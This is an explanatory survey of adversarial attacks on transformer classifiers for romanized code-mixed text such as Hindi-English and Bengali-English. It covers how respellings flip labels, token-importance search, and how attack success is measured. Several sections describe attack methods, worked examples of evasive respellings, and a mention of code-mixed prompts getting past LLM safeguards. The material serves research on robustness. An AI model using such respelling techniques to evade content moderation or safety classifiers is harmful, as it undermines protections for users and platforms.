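# Adversarial robustness of transformer text classifiers for low-resource code-mixed languages

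## Code-mixed text, the classifiers that read it, and what an attack is

A text classifier sorts messages into a fixed set of labels, such as positive and negative or offensive and harmless. Its adversarial robustness is its ability to keep giving the right label when someone alters a message to cause a mistake. Most research on adversarial robustness concerns English, which has standard spellings. But many bilingual people combine two languages in one message and type both in Latin letters, even when one language has its own script and no standard spelling in Latin letters. Most classifiers that label such messages today are transformers, the neural-network design behind BERT and its successors, and a small spelling change can flip the label they give.

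### One message in two languages

*Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text* (Srivastava and Singh, 2021) discusses a social-media message that opens "bus office me hn, Sat thora thanda hota hay" and continues "kaam k point of view say you know". It roughly means "just at the office, Saturdays are a bit slow as far as work goes, you know". "Office", "point of view" and "you know" are English. "Thora thanda hota hay", literally "is a little cold", is Hindi.

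Code-mixing is the use of words or phrases from two or more languages within one message or sentence. Das and Gambäck (2014), in *Identifying Languages at the Word Level in Code-Mixed Indian Social Media Text*, use "code-mixing" for changes of language within a sentence and "code-switching" for changes between sentences. They found both in Facebook posts from two Indian campuses. About 60% of the language changes in the Bengali-English posts and 55% in the Hindi-English posts fell within sentences, and another 8% or so fell within single words, as when a student wrote "admirer der", an English noun with a Bengali plural ending. Mazumder and Anil (2026), in the survey *A Two-Way Street*, use the two terms interchangeably, as much of the literature does.

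The Hindi half of the office message is romanized text, meaning that the writer typed it in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, Hindi's own script. Transliteration rewrites a word in another script while keeping its sound, and back-transliteration converts a romanized word to its native script. Back-transliteration turns "thanda" into ठंडा, whereas translation turns it into "cold". Parikh and Solorio (2021) point out that software built for Devanagari cannot process romanized Hindi-English posts.

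Romanized Hindi also has no fixed spelling. The office worker typed "hn" and "hay" where others type "hun" and "hai". *Sentiment Analysis of Code-Mixed Social Media Text (Hinglish)* (2021) lists twelve spellings of the everyday word for "good" from a single dataset, including "acha", "achha" and "acchha". The choices multiply across a sentence. *Bollyrics* (2020), a paper on generating song lyrics, identifies six places in "ye jaruri hai" ("it is necessary") where a writer has two options, such as j or z, which makes $2^6 = 64$ ways to write the sentence. According to *Automatic Normalization of Word Variations in Code-Mixed Social Media Text* (2018), some Hindi writers double a long vowel ("khaaya") and others don't ("khaya"), accents affect spelling, people stretch letters for emphasis, and some drop most vowels, leaving just enough consonants for a reader to guess the word.

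Datasets differ in how heavily their writers mix. The usual measure is the Code-Mixing Index (CMI), which Das and Gambäck introduced. For a message of $n$ tokens (words and symbols), of which $u$ belong to no particular language,

$$\text{CMI} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\max_i w_i}{n - u}\right)$$

where $w_i$ is the number of words in language $i$. A message in one language scores 0, and so by definition does a message made up only of names, abbreviations and smileys. The office message has 20 tokens. Three of them (the user name it addresses, the comma and the smiley) are language-independent, and a human annotator tagged 9 of the other 17 as Hindi and 8 as English. Its CMI is therefore $100 \times (1 - 9/17) \approx 47$, close to 50, the most that two languages can reach.

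The index depends on accurate language tags. The annotator tagged "bus" as English, but here it is almost certainly the Hindi *bas* ("just"), spelled like the English word. Retagging it would lower the score to about 41. Averages also depend on which messages are included. Das and Gambäck's Bengali-English corpus averages 24.5 over the messages that mix languages but 5.2 over all messages, because 79% of them don't mix. Word order doesn't affect the index, so when Srivastava and Singh shuffled Hindi-English sentences into nonsense, the scores stayed the same.

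Code-mixed text is usually low-resource, meaning it has little labelled data, little pretraining text, or few tools such as spelling dictionaries. This can be true even when both languages have many speakers. *CodeMixBench* (Yang and Chai, 2025) lists 610 million speakers for Hindi and 273 million for Bengali. It classes both as mid-resource because they make up 0.185% and 0.106% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, compared with 45.5% for English. It classes Tamil (0.042%) and Malayalam (0.022%) as low-resource. Labelled code-mixed datasets tend to be small. Of the ten Hindi-English datasets that Srivastava and Singh examined, six have fewer than 5,000 items, and the one that Gupta (2019) used in *"Hinglish" Language* to detect offensive tweets has 3,189.

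### From the message to a label

A transformer classifier first uses a subword tokenizer to split the message into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A frequent word such as "office" usually has its own entry, while "thanda" may be split into two or three pieces, and another spelling of it may produce different pieces. The model then looks up a vector (a list of several hundred numbers) for each piece and adds information about the piece's position.

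These vectors pass through a stack of attention layers, twelve in the standard-size models, where each piece's vector takes in information from all the others. From every vector a layer computes three new ones by means of learned matrices: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight of piece $j$ in the new vector for piece $i$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

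where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the new vector is the weighted sum $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. Each layer does this several times in parallel and then applies a small further network to every position. In this way the vector for "thanda" can come to depend on "kaam" ("work"), which is what separates a slow Saturday from a cold one.

After the last transformer layer, one vector $h$ represents the whole message. In BERT-type models, it is usually the vector of a special marker at the start of the text. A classification layer then computes class probabilities, $p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned and softmax makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to 1. The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability. If "negative" has probability 0.51 and "neutral" has 0.49, a slight shift in $h$ can change the label.

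The learned numbers come from two rounds of training. In pretraining, developers hide some of the pieces in a very large body of unlabelled text and adjust the model until it predicts them well, which gives it general knowledge of words and their contexts. In fine-tuning, they train the pretrained model and a new final layer on labelled messages for one task. Mazumder and Anil describe fine-tuning a multilingual model as the default for code-mixed text, with the weakness that these models get little code-mixed text in pretraining. The model then has to learn both the task and much of the spelling from a few thousand labelled messages.

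A few pretrained models recur in this literature. Google pretrained multilingual BERT (mBERT) on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, and Facebook pretrained XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R) on Common Crawl text in 100 languages. MuRIL, another Google model, covers English and 16 Indian languages, and its pretraining text includes both transliterated and native-script material. HingBERT and the related Hinglish models were made by continued pretraining, which means their developers trained existing BERT-type models further on unlabelled Hindi-English posts before training them for any task. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 327 studies, reports that these Hinglish models outperform mBERT and XLM-R. That comparison used ordinary text, so it does not establish how the models rank when an attacker chooses the spellings.

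### What makes a respelling an attack

An adversarial example is a perturbed input, chosen by a search, that makes a classifier give a wrong label. Das, Basak and colleagues (2021), in *AdvCodeMix*, which they present as the first general framework for attacking code-mixed classifiers, state the condition formally. Let $F$ be the classifier and $x$ a message. A valid adversarial example $x_{adv}$ satisfies

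$$F(x) \neq F(x_{adv}) \quad \text{and} \quad S(x, x_{adv}) \geq \epsilon$$

where $S$ measures similarity of meaning and grammar, and $\epsilon$ is the least similarity that the definition allows. Without the second condition the exercise would be trivial, since anyone can change the label by writing a different message. The first condition requires only that the label change, which amounts to a new mistake only if the original label was right; studies differ on which inputs they count.

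One Bengali-English test message from Das and colleagues reads "vai eita hobe na vai tmio jao vai plz vai vipode pore jabo", roughly "bro, this won't do, you go too, please, I'll get into trouble". Its correct label is negative. Respelling "eita" as "eeeta" and "vipode" as "vipoode" made a transformer classifier return "neutral". mBERT still returned "negative" when the attack could alter up to four words. With a limit of eight it returned "positive", but the attack had turned "vipode pore jabo" into "vipodeeee p0re xbo", which a Bengali reader would be unlikely to take for a typing slip. Das and colleagues had no model that could compute $S$ for code-mixed sentences, so they asked volunteers to rate similarity from 0 (closest to the original) to 4. The volunteers gave this version 0.2, which is generous. In practice, the second half of the definition depends on human judgements like this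 one.

A threat model sets out what the attacker knows, wants and may do. Work on code-mixed classifiers usually assumes a black-box attack, in which the attacker can submit messages and observe the outputs but cannot access the model's weights or gradients. The attack is also usually untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. *Elevating Code-mixed Text Handling through Auditory Information of Words* (2023) sets this goal for attacks on classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa (a later version of BERT with a better training recipe). The attacker may use phonetic respellings, which change a word's letters but roughly keep its sound, and must preserve the text's meaning.

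A black-box attacker may still see much of the classifier's output. The search in *AdvCodeMix* ranks words by token importance, which is how much the output changes when one word is masked, so it needs the probability of each class. Someone posting on a social network generally learns only whether the post stayed up.

An attack can use the same respellings that people use every day. The Bengali message already had "vai" and "vipode" before anyone attacked it, where other writers would put "bhai" and "bipode", and one of the respellings in *AdvCodeMix*, "bhalo" to "valo", also replaces "bh" with "v". Unlike an everyday writer, an attacking program tries variants against a particular classifier and keeps the one that worsens its prediction, so a classifier can handle the spellings people typically use and still fail on the worst of them.

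For the same reason, comparing fixed versions of a text differs from measuring robustness to an attack. *BanglaShield* (2026) gives each Bengali prompt a native-script, a romanized and a code-mixed form under the same label. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) tests whether clean and code-mixed versions of the same content lead to different moderation actions. These comparisons can show that a system is unstable, but stable results set no lower limit on accuracy against an attacker who picks the form after seeing the classifier's outputs.

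### Who respells words, and why

Most people who write "acha" or "achha" aren't thinking about a classifier. Researchers respell words deliberately to find weaknesses, and people who want to get abusive or dangerous requests through have a motive to do the same. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) cites red-teaming studies in which researchers, acting as attackers, got code-mixed prompts past the safeguards of large language models.

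Some people who evade automated moderation have legitimate things to say. In August 2026 the Hindustan Times described the case of Tanaya Narendra, a doctor and one of India's best-known sexual-health educators, who spells sex as "seggs" in her video subtitles. Two years earlier, Meta had told her that it would no longer recommend her account to people who didn't follow it. She changed her vocabulary instead of appealing. Other creators write "corn" for porn and "unalive" for suicide. These words are mostly English, and the article relies on creators' accounts of the platforms, not on tests of a classifier. The case still matters because a classifier that recognizes every respelling will also recognize "seggs". If it wrongly treats medical information as explicit content, making it more robust will make that error harder to avoid.

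### Which languages have been studied

Das and colleagues attacked sentiment classifiers for Hindi-English (1,846 test messages, mean CMI 18.57) and Bengali-English (943 test messages, mean CMI 22.1). Most of the direct evidence still comes from these two language pairs.

Tamil, Malayalam and Kannada mixed with English have datasets and classifiers but no well-known attack of this kind. Sheth and colleagues list labelled datasets for all three. The three languages are Dravidian, and Mazumder and Anil credit shared tasks (public competitions on a common dataset) with making fine-tuned multilingual models the norm for that family. An obscure or recent attack paper may well exist, and the same uncertainty applies to Swahili and Tagalog mixed with English. Gupta and colleagues use Swahili-English as their example of a pair for which a developer may have no training data.

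*'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) examined how consistently large language models detect hate speech across scripts. Every model tested was most stable on a dataset in Roman Urdu (Urdu in Latin letters) and one mixing Roman Urdu with English, ahead of Urdu in Nastaliq, its conventional script. However, there was only one dataset for each condition, and the mixed one is labelled for emotion rather than harm. Stability on messages as people wrote them also does not measure resistance to an attacker's search for changes that fool the model.

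Results for Hindi and Bengali will carry over unevenly to other languages. Tamil, Malayalam, Kannada and Urdu have their own scripts, so an attacker can vary their romanized spellings in a similar way, but would need a separate list of interchangeable letters for each language. Swahili and Tagalog normally use Latin letters and have standard spellings, so an attacker has no loose romanization to exploit and would have to rely on repeated letters, shorthand, or swapping a word for its English equivalent.

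## Why a different spelling can change the prediction

A transformer classifier works on vocabulary entries, not on letters. When someone adds or drops a letter, the tokenizer may split the word into different entries, so the model looks up different vectors and the vector $h$ for the whole message changes. Whether the label changes depends on how far $h$ moves, in which direction, and how close it already was to the boundary with another label.

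For two labels, the final layer gives

$$\ln\frac{p_{neg}}{p_{neu}} = (w_{neg} - w_{neu}) \cdot h + (b_{neg} - b_{neu})$$

where $w_{neg}$ and $b_{neg}$ are the parts of $W$ and $b$ that belong to "negative", and likewise for "neutral". A respelling that turns $h$ into $h + \delta$ changes the left-hand side by $(w_{neg} - w_{neu}) \cdot \delta$. In the earlier example of 0.51 against 0.49, a drop of just over 0.04 swaps the labels. At 0.95 against 0.05 the drop has to exceed 2.94, about seventy times as much. The same respelling can therefore be harmless in one message and decisive in another.

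### How a tokenizer splits a respelled word

BERT and mBERT use a tokenizer called WordPiece. It takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of a word, then repeats this on the rest of the word until nothing remains. The marker "##" shows that a piece continues a word. According to *Code-Mix Sentiment Analysis on Hinglish Tweets* (2026), mBERT splits "likhna", Hindi for "to write", into li, ##kh, and ##na.

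That split mostly determines how the tokenizer splits other spellings of the word. Because the tokenizer chose "li", the vocabulary cannot contain "lik" or "likh" as the start of a word. The second and third rows below are illustrative and follow from the matching rule, not from running the tokenizer. They assume that the vocabulary has no unlikely long entry such as "likhnaa".

| Spelling | Pieces | Basis |
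|---|---|---|
| likhna | li, ##kh, ##na | documented |
| likhnaa (doubled vowel) | li, ##kh, then either ##naa or ##na, ##a | illustrative |
| likna (dropped h) | li, then ##kna, or ##kn, ##a, or ##k, ##na | illustrative |

*Code-Mix Sentiment Analysis on Hinglish Tweets* presents this overlap as an advantage, since variants that share pieces also share part of their representation. That is fair for "likhnaa". But "li" carries very little information about writing (it is also an Italian pronoun, and mBERT's languages share one vocabulary), so the attention layers have to recover the meaning from the whole sequence. "Likna" changes the middle of that sequence. Any respelling that adds a piece also moves every later piece one position along.

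Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the other common method, starts with single characters or bytes, merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new vocabulary entry, and repeats this thousands of times. On new text it applies the same merges in the same order. *Comparative analysis of subword tokenization approaches for Indian languages* (2025) shows that these methods can split the same native-script Hindi words differently. A SentencePiece tokenizer kept मधुमेह ("diabetes") whole, while WordPiece and BPE both split it into मधु and मेह. Only BPE also split ग्रस्त ("afflicted") in two. A respelling may therefore change one model's pieces only slightly and another's a great deal.

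All these methods give long pieces to frequent strings. A spelling that was rare in the tokenizer's training text is split into short pieces. It was probably rare in the pretraining data too, so it is hard to tell whether an error comes from the short pieces or from the spelling's rarity in pretraining.

### Fragmentation, rarity and lost distinctions

Three things could explain why a model handles a romanized word badly. The tokenizer may split the word into pieces too short to mean much. The model may have seen too few examples of the spelling in pretraining to learn what it means, however the tokenizer splits it. Romanization may also remove distinctions that the native script makes. In romanized Nepali, for instance, पनि ("also") and पानी ("water") can both be spelled "pani".

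The distinctions lost in romanization can explain why a model does worse on romanized text than on native script. They explain less about respelling attacks, because someone who changes "likhna" to "likna" starts from text that is already romanized. In those attacks, lost distinctions matter mainly when the new spelling matches another word, as "bus" did for the Hindi *bas* in the office message.

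Researchers can isolate the effect of fragmentation by keeping the text the same and changing only how it is split into tokens. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) did this for multilingual question answering and found that accuracy generally fell as the tokens got smaller. English was comparatively stable, and with Qwen3-8B its accuracy stayed near normal at every level of fragmentation. Salvin and Hingmire (2026), in *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, cite Ghosh and Jyothi's research on alternative splits in 27 languages, in which Llama-3.1-8B's performance fell by a relative 23.7% on average. *Broken Tokens?* (2025), however, found instruction-tuned models surprisingly robust to token sequences they had not seen in training. These findings are compatible if models learn this robustness from large amounts of text in a language,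 as the stability of English suggests. Models would then have little of it for romanized Hindi and Bengali. All of these studies tested generative models, though, and a small fine-tuned classifier may react differently.

Fragmentation can also accompany failures without being their main cause. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) examined how language models match names across scripts in Hindi and Marathi. In Marathi, the items with the most fragmented Devanagari gained the most from a switch to Latin letters. But token ratios and similar surface features barely predicted which items were sensitive to script, scoring 0.56 to 0.60 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Predictions from the model's internal states scored 0.86 to 0.96. Reducing fragmentation in the ways the study tried did not restore performance. *TokSuite* (2025), which measures the effects of tokenizer choice, found a similar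 pattern in Chinese. Romanization made the text easier to segment, but accuracy still fell by 60% on average relative to native script.

To test whether a spelling's rarity affects the prediction, researchers can keep the spellings the same and change the pretraining. The HingBERT models allow this comparison, and *L3Cube-HingCorpus and HingBERT* (2022) reports that they outperformed mBERT and XLM-R on every task tried. Continued pretraining normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so better word splits are unlikely to explain the gain. Familiarity with the spellings probably explains some of it, but the models also learned the slang, topics and grammar of code-mixed posts.

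Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary*. They pretrained 16 models from scratch, using four ways of writing the text and four sets of languages. Romanized text gave the best results in 11 of 12 settings. One set included Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On the languages that this set's models had seen in pretraining, romanized text scored about the same as native text, with 0.845 against 0.841 for recognizing names and 0.627 against 0.624 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. This suggests that romanization doesn't remove much of the information these tasks need. But a program romanized the text, so the experiment didn't test how models handle the different ways people spell the same word.

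### Romanized Bangla takes fewer tokens and still does worse

Jawad, Jim and colleagues (2026) tested all three explanations on Bangla (Bengali) in *5-DIALECTS-BN*. They collected 6,000 utterances in five regional dialects from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit, news sites and older datasets. Native speakers rejected about a third of the candidates, including those with a lot of English, so the results apply to romanized Bangla and only indirectly to Bangla-English code-mixing. Each utterance has a native-script version, a romanized version, translations into Standard Bangla and English, and a label of "subjective" or "objective". Second annotators independently labelled 1,500 of the utterances, and their agreement with the first was good (Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

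Jawad and colleagues then gave seven language models the same items in both scripts, about 100 for each dialect and for Standard Bangla. The models translated the items into English, rewrote the dialect items as Standard Bangla, and picked a subjectivity label, the task closest to sentiment classification. The researchers also fine-tuned the four open models separately for each script on 160 examples per dialect. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

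With a plain prompt, the script made little difference to the subjectivity labels. Gemini 3 Flash went from an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 69.6 on native script to 67.0 on romanized text, and GPT-4o-mini from 54.8 to 54.3. Qwen-3-4B and Mistral-7B did slightly better on romanized text. After fine-tuning, all four open models did clearly worse on it:

| Model | Tokens per character, native | Tokens per character, romanized | Romanized tokens per native token, same item | F1, native | F1, romanized |
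|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-4B | 0.395 | 0.363 | 1.002 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 1.065 | 0.398 | 0.398 | 77.3 | 69.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.145 | 0.424 | 0.394 | 78.3 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.250 | 0.397 | 0.338 | 78.4 | 70.2 |

Token count alone cannot account for the drop in F1 on romanized text. Llama's tokenizer works on bytes, and a Bangla character takes up three of them, so native script can require more than one token per character. The same utterance took about a third as many tokens in Latin letters. Llama should therefore have done much better on romanized text if high token counts were the problem, but its F1 fell by 8.2 points. Gemma used almost the same number of tokens in both scripts, and its F1 fell by 8.0 points.

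Whether romanizing saves tokens depends on the tokenizer. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) found that GPT-4's tokenizer needed 0.25 to 0.53 times as many tokens for romanized text in South Asian languages as for native script. Sarvam-1's tokenizer was the most efficient on Devanagari but the least efficient on romanized text. Many code-mixed classifiers build on XLM-R, and Salvin and Hingmire found that romanizing raised its tokens per word, relative to English, by between 15% (Gujarati) and 78% (Tamil). Each token also carried less information in all five languages they studied, including Hindi. Fragmentation may therefore be a bigger problem for an XLM-R classifier than the Bangla results suggest.

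Comparing averages can hide what happens to individual items, so Jawad and colleagues also ran a regression. For each item $i$ it relates the loss in translation quality to the relative number of tokens:

$$Q_i^{native} - Q_i^{roman} = \alpha + \beta \times \frac{\text{tokens}_i^{roman}}{\text{tokens}_i^{native}} + \varepsilon_i$$

$Q$ is COMET, a neural network's score of translation quality. The slope $\beta$ was positive for all four fine-tuned models, from 7.86 for Gemma ($p = 0.035$) to 60.92 for Llama ($p < 0.001$). For Llama, an item whose token ratio was 0.1 higher tended to lose about 6 more COMET points. Romanized Bangla is compact on average, but the items that save the fewest tokens tend to lose the most translation quality. This regression can't separate the effect of fragmentation from that of rarity, because unfamiliar words tend to break into more pieces. Jawad and colleagues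 treat the extra pieces more as a sign of a damaged, ambiguous spelling than as the damage itself.

When Salvin and Hingmire romanized a flawless Malayalam translation, its COMET score fell from 94.4 to 56.2, even though the content was the same. The translations in the Bangla experiment are in English, so this bias against romanized text would affect the regression only if COMET also received the source sentence in romanized form.

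Jawad and colleagues tested whether romanization loses distinctions made in Bangla script by using fixed rules to convert romanized text back to that script. They had two models translate the original, romanized and converted text, and scored the translations with chrF++, which matches short runs of characters and words. Gemini scored 62.1 on the original, 57.8 on the romanized text and 55.6 on the converted text, while Mistral scored 29.4, 23.2 and 22.5. Converting the text back did not improve either model's score, and they conclude that romanization had irreversibly destroyed the information.

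That conclusion is too strong. The rules got 14% to 21% of the characters wrong and reproduced only 2% to 14% of the items exactly, so the models received badly misspelled Bangla. This shows that letter-by-letter rules can't undo the romanization, but a converter that uses context might do better, and Bangla speakers read romanized text every day.

Their own comparison of romanization schemes also counts against the idea that merged letters are the main problem. The main experiments use a convention called Avro, which, as they apply it, writes long and short *i* alike. ITRANS and ISO-15919 keep many of the distinctions that this convention merges, ITRANS with capital letters and ISO-15919 with accents and dots. If merging were the main problem, these two schemes should have reduced the loss. For GPT-4o-mini, the loss against native script grew from 7.0 chrF++ points with Avro to 21.7 with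 ITRANS and 20.1 with ISO-15919, and for Mistral it roughly doubled. Only Gemini did marginally better with ISO-15919 (a loss of 4.2 instead of 4.6). The rarity of these spellings explains the pattern more easily, since few people type messages with capitals in the middle of words or dots under consonants.

Some of the translation results also look odd. All four fine-tuned models lose exactly 12.0 points on BLEU, a score that counts matching word sequences, while their chrF++ scores fall by 43 to 47 points. Two scores for the same translations would not normally diverge so far. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, five of the seven models scored higher on BLEU with romanized input than with native script. The subjectivity scores are safer evidence. They show a loss of about 8 points after fine-tuning, probably caused by a mixture of rarity and ambiguity.

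### What text romanized by rule leaves out

Rule-based romanization produces only one spelling for each word, so it can't show how spelling variation affects a model. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) converted Nepali instructions and answers to lower-case ITRANS and fine-tuned three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters on 9,000 examples. This scheme always writes नेपाल as "nepala", although people usually write "Nepal". They state that their benchmark does not test robustness to spelling variation or code-switching.

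In the study's sample of 1,233 Nepali sentences, 3.8% of distinct romanized words in lower-case ITRANS each represented two or more original words. These were common words, such as "pani", and made up 13.8% of the running text. The 13.8% is a limit on how often this kind of ambiguity arises, not an error rate, because the rest of the sentence usually shows whether "pani" means "also" or "water", and sentiment classification often doesn't depend on the difference.

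Fragmentation again did not predict the ranking. Gemma-2-2B split romanized Nepali the least, at 2.72 tokens per word, but scored worst on every measure, so picking the model with the fewest tokens per word can be a mistake. Fragmentation could still be harmful, because Gemma-2-2B is also the smallest of the three models and had the least pretraining text, which may explain its low scores.

Text that people romanize themselves comes closer to real use. The Dakshina dataset has 10,000 Wikipedia strings in each of 12 South Asian languages, which native speakers romanized by hand. But they were working carefully on formal prose, and *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* warns that casual messages may tokenize differently. Even on Dakshina's human spellings, the top prediction of a learned converter cited by Salvin and Hingmire was the correct native-script word only 60.5% of the time, and most of its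 errors were a wrong vowel or consonant.

Spelling varies more in social-media posts. *Towards Sub-Word Level Compositions for Sentiment Analysis of Hindi-English Code Mixed Text* (2016) found "bahut", "bohot", "bauhat" and "bhaut" for the Hindi word for "very" in a single dataset, along with shortened phrases such as "bhut bdiya" ("very good"). A list like this shows which spellings exist but not how often people use each one. A test set needs those frequencies to measure everyday reliability, because a model that fails on "bauhat" may rarely receive it as input.

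### Whether scarce data makes a model easier to attack

If rarity is a large part of the problem, models for languages with little text should be easier to fool. Lent (2025) tested this in *Beyond Weaponization* by changing words in 70 languages, which she classed as low-resource (29), medium (33) or high (8). She fine-tuned over 3,000 topic classifiers on two datasets, Taxi1500 (Bible verses) and SIB200 (sentences from Wikimedia sites). Each dataset has the same number of training examples in every language, 860 in Taxi1500 and 701 in SIB200, so the languages differ in the amount of pretraining text but not labelled data.

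One attack adapts TextFooler, a well-known method for English. It ranks the words by token importance, deleting each word in turn. Then it tries replacing the most important words with their nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors, and it keeps the first replacement that changes the label. The other attack translates the sentence into Zulu and back by machine and submits the slightly garbled result. Lent counts only sentences that the classifier originally got right, about 134 per classifier on average. For the 45 languages that all the main models cover, these are the average attack success rates against XLM-R base:

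| Attack and dataset | Low-resource | Medium-resource | High-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitution, SIB200 | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Word substitution, Taxi1500 | 54% | 62% | 56% |
| Translation to Zulu and back, SIB200 | 14% | 15% | 11% |
| Translation to Zulu and back, Taxi1500 | 20% | 21% | 17% |

On SIB200, word substitution worked noticeably better in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. On the Bible verses, it worked best in medium-resource languages and almost equally well in the other two groups. The groups are small (8 low-resource and 7 high-resource languages), and success rates vary widely within them.

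The monolingual models allow a cleaner comparison because two versions have the same 125 million parameters but different amounts of pretraining text, 100 MB and 1,000 MB. On SIB200, the extra text cut the success rate of word substitution from 56% to 50% in low-resource languages and from 54% to 45% in medium-resource ones. On Taxi1500, the rate rose from 62% to 65% in low-resource languages and did not change in medium-resource ones. More pretraining text therefore seems to help when it resembles the task, which would make sense if familiarity with the words protects a model. Model size and multilingual pretraining also mattered. XLM-R and Glot500, a model for 511 languages, usually resisted attacks better than the monolingual models.

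A lack of training text can affect the attack as well as the classifier. Attacks that use word vectors trained on little text choose worse replacement words, which may change the label because they change the sentence. Lent asked speakers of eight languages, including Hindi and Bengali, to check 80 attacked sentences. They judged that 94% kept their original topic but only 36% were both fluent and grammatical.

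The study includes no romanized code-mixed messages and no attack that respells words on purpose. Some misspellings appear anyway because a word's nearest neighbour is sometimes a typo. In one English example, "book" becomes "boook". The speakers classed a quarter of the changes as typos, but Lent does not report how often these changed the label compared with real synonyms.

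## How attack success and robustness are measured

Lent's success rates are the percentage of correctly labelled sentences that the classifier mislabels after the attack. Other studies divide by the whole test set, and some also count sentences that were mislabelled before the attack as successes. The same attack on the same classifier can therefore have a success rate of 40%, 50% or 60%, depending on the definition.

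In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels 100 romanized Hindi-English messages, 50 offensive and 50 harmless, and gets 80 right, 40 of each kind. An attacker then respells words in the messages, causing the classifier to mislabel 40 of those 80. The 20 messages it had already mislabeled stay mislabeled.

### Accuracy, F1 and success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of messages that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. Accuracy after attack is the same share once the attack has changed the messages. For $N$ messages $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$,

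$$A_{clean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[F(x_i) = y_i] \qquad A_{att} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[F(x'_i) = y_i]$$

where $x'_i$ is the message as the attack leaves it and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the example these are 80% and 40%. The absolute drop, $A_{clean} - A_{att}$, is 40 percentage points, and the relative drop, $(A_{clean} - A_{att})/A_{clean}$, is 50%. A classifier that falls from 50% to 25% has the same relative drop but loses only 25 points, so the absolute drop on its own flatters classifiers that were poor to begin with.

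*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) computes the absolute drop for each message and then averages the differences. The result is the same, but this method records which messages changed, and the paired tests described below need that information.

Many studies of code-mixed text report macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because it gives a rare label as much weight as a common one. For each label,

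$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of messages that correctly received the label, $FP$ the number that wrongly received it, and $FN$ the number that should have received it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the labels. It is 0.80 in the example before the attack. If the 40 new errors are split evenly between offensive and harmless messages, it falls to 0.40. If all 40 are offensive messages that now pass as harmless, F1 is 0 for "offensive" and 0.57 for "harmless", and macro-F1 is 0.29. Accuracy after attack is 40% either way, although in the second case the classifier no longer catches a single offensive message.

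*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is a guide to testing defences that draws mostly on image classification. It notes that malware defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. A study of offensive-language classifiers should likewise report the errors for each label separately.

Attack success rate is the measure that causes the most confusion. All three of these versions describe the same attack:

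| What counts as a success | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label becomes wrong (40) | Messages labelled correctly before the attack (80) | 50% |
| Correct label becomes wrong (40) | All messages (100) | 40% |
| Any wrong label after the attack (60) | All messages (100) | 60% |

Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the classifier must first get the input right. *Elevating Code-mixed Text Handling through Auditory Information of Words* starts from correctly classified messages, which points to the first version. *GenFighter* (2024) divides by the number of "total attempted texts", which is clear only if the reader knows which texts the attack attempted. The first version is the most useful because it converts directly into accuracy:

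$$A_{att} = A_{clean} \times (1 - ASR)$$

In the example, accuracy after attack is $0.80 \times (1 - 0.50) = 0.40$. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) instead defines adversarial accuracy as 100 minus the success rate. Here that gives 50%, 60% or 40%, depending on how success rate is defined, and only 40% is correct.

The definition of success can be unclear even within one paper. Das and colleagues describe a success as a change from the classifier's first prediction, but their pseudocode compares the new prediction with the correct label. Under the pseudocode, a message that was misclassified from the start counts as a success at the first respelling, unless that respelling happens to correct it. Their results fit the pseudocode. If every wrong label counted as a success, the success rate and the F1 score after attack would add up to about 1, and in all 30 of their results for Hindi-English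 and Bengali-English the sum is between 0.94 and 1.06. Their success rates are therefore probably of the third kind, and higher than the first kind would be.

### How much the attack changes and what it costs

The perturbation ratio is the number of changed words divided by the number of words in the message, so changing two words in a 12-word message gives a ratio of 17%. A fixed limit on changed words allows a higher ratio in shorter messages. The messages that Das and colleagues attacked average 12 words in Hindi-English and 15 in Bengali-English, so their largest limit, eight words, allows changes to more than half of a typical message.

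Levenshtein distance, the usual version of edit distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. It is 1 from "likhna" to "likna" and 2 from "bhalo" to "valo".

An attack can change a text's meaning even when the edit distance is small. In romanized Hindi, one substitution turns "hai" ("is") into "nai", a common short spelling of "not", which reverses the meaning of "acha hai" ("it's good"). Replacing "bacha" with "baby" takes three edits but keeps the meaning. A limit of one or two edits would therefore allow the first change and reject the second. Edit distance is also of little use for attacks that change a word's script, because they replace every letter.

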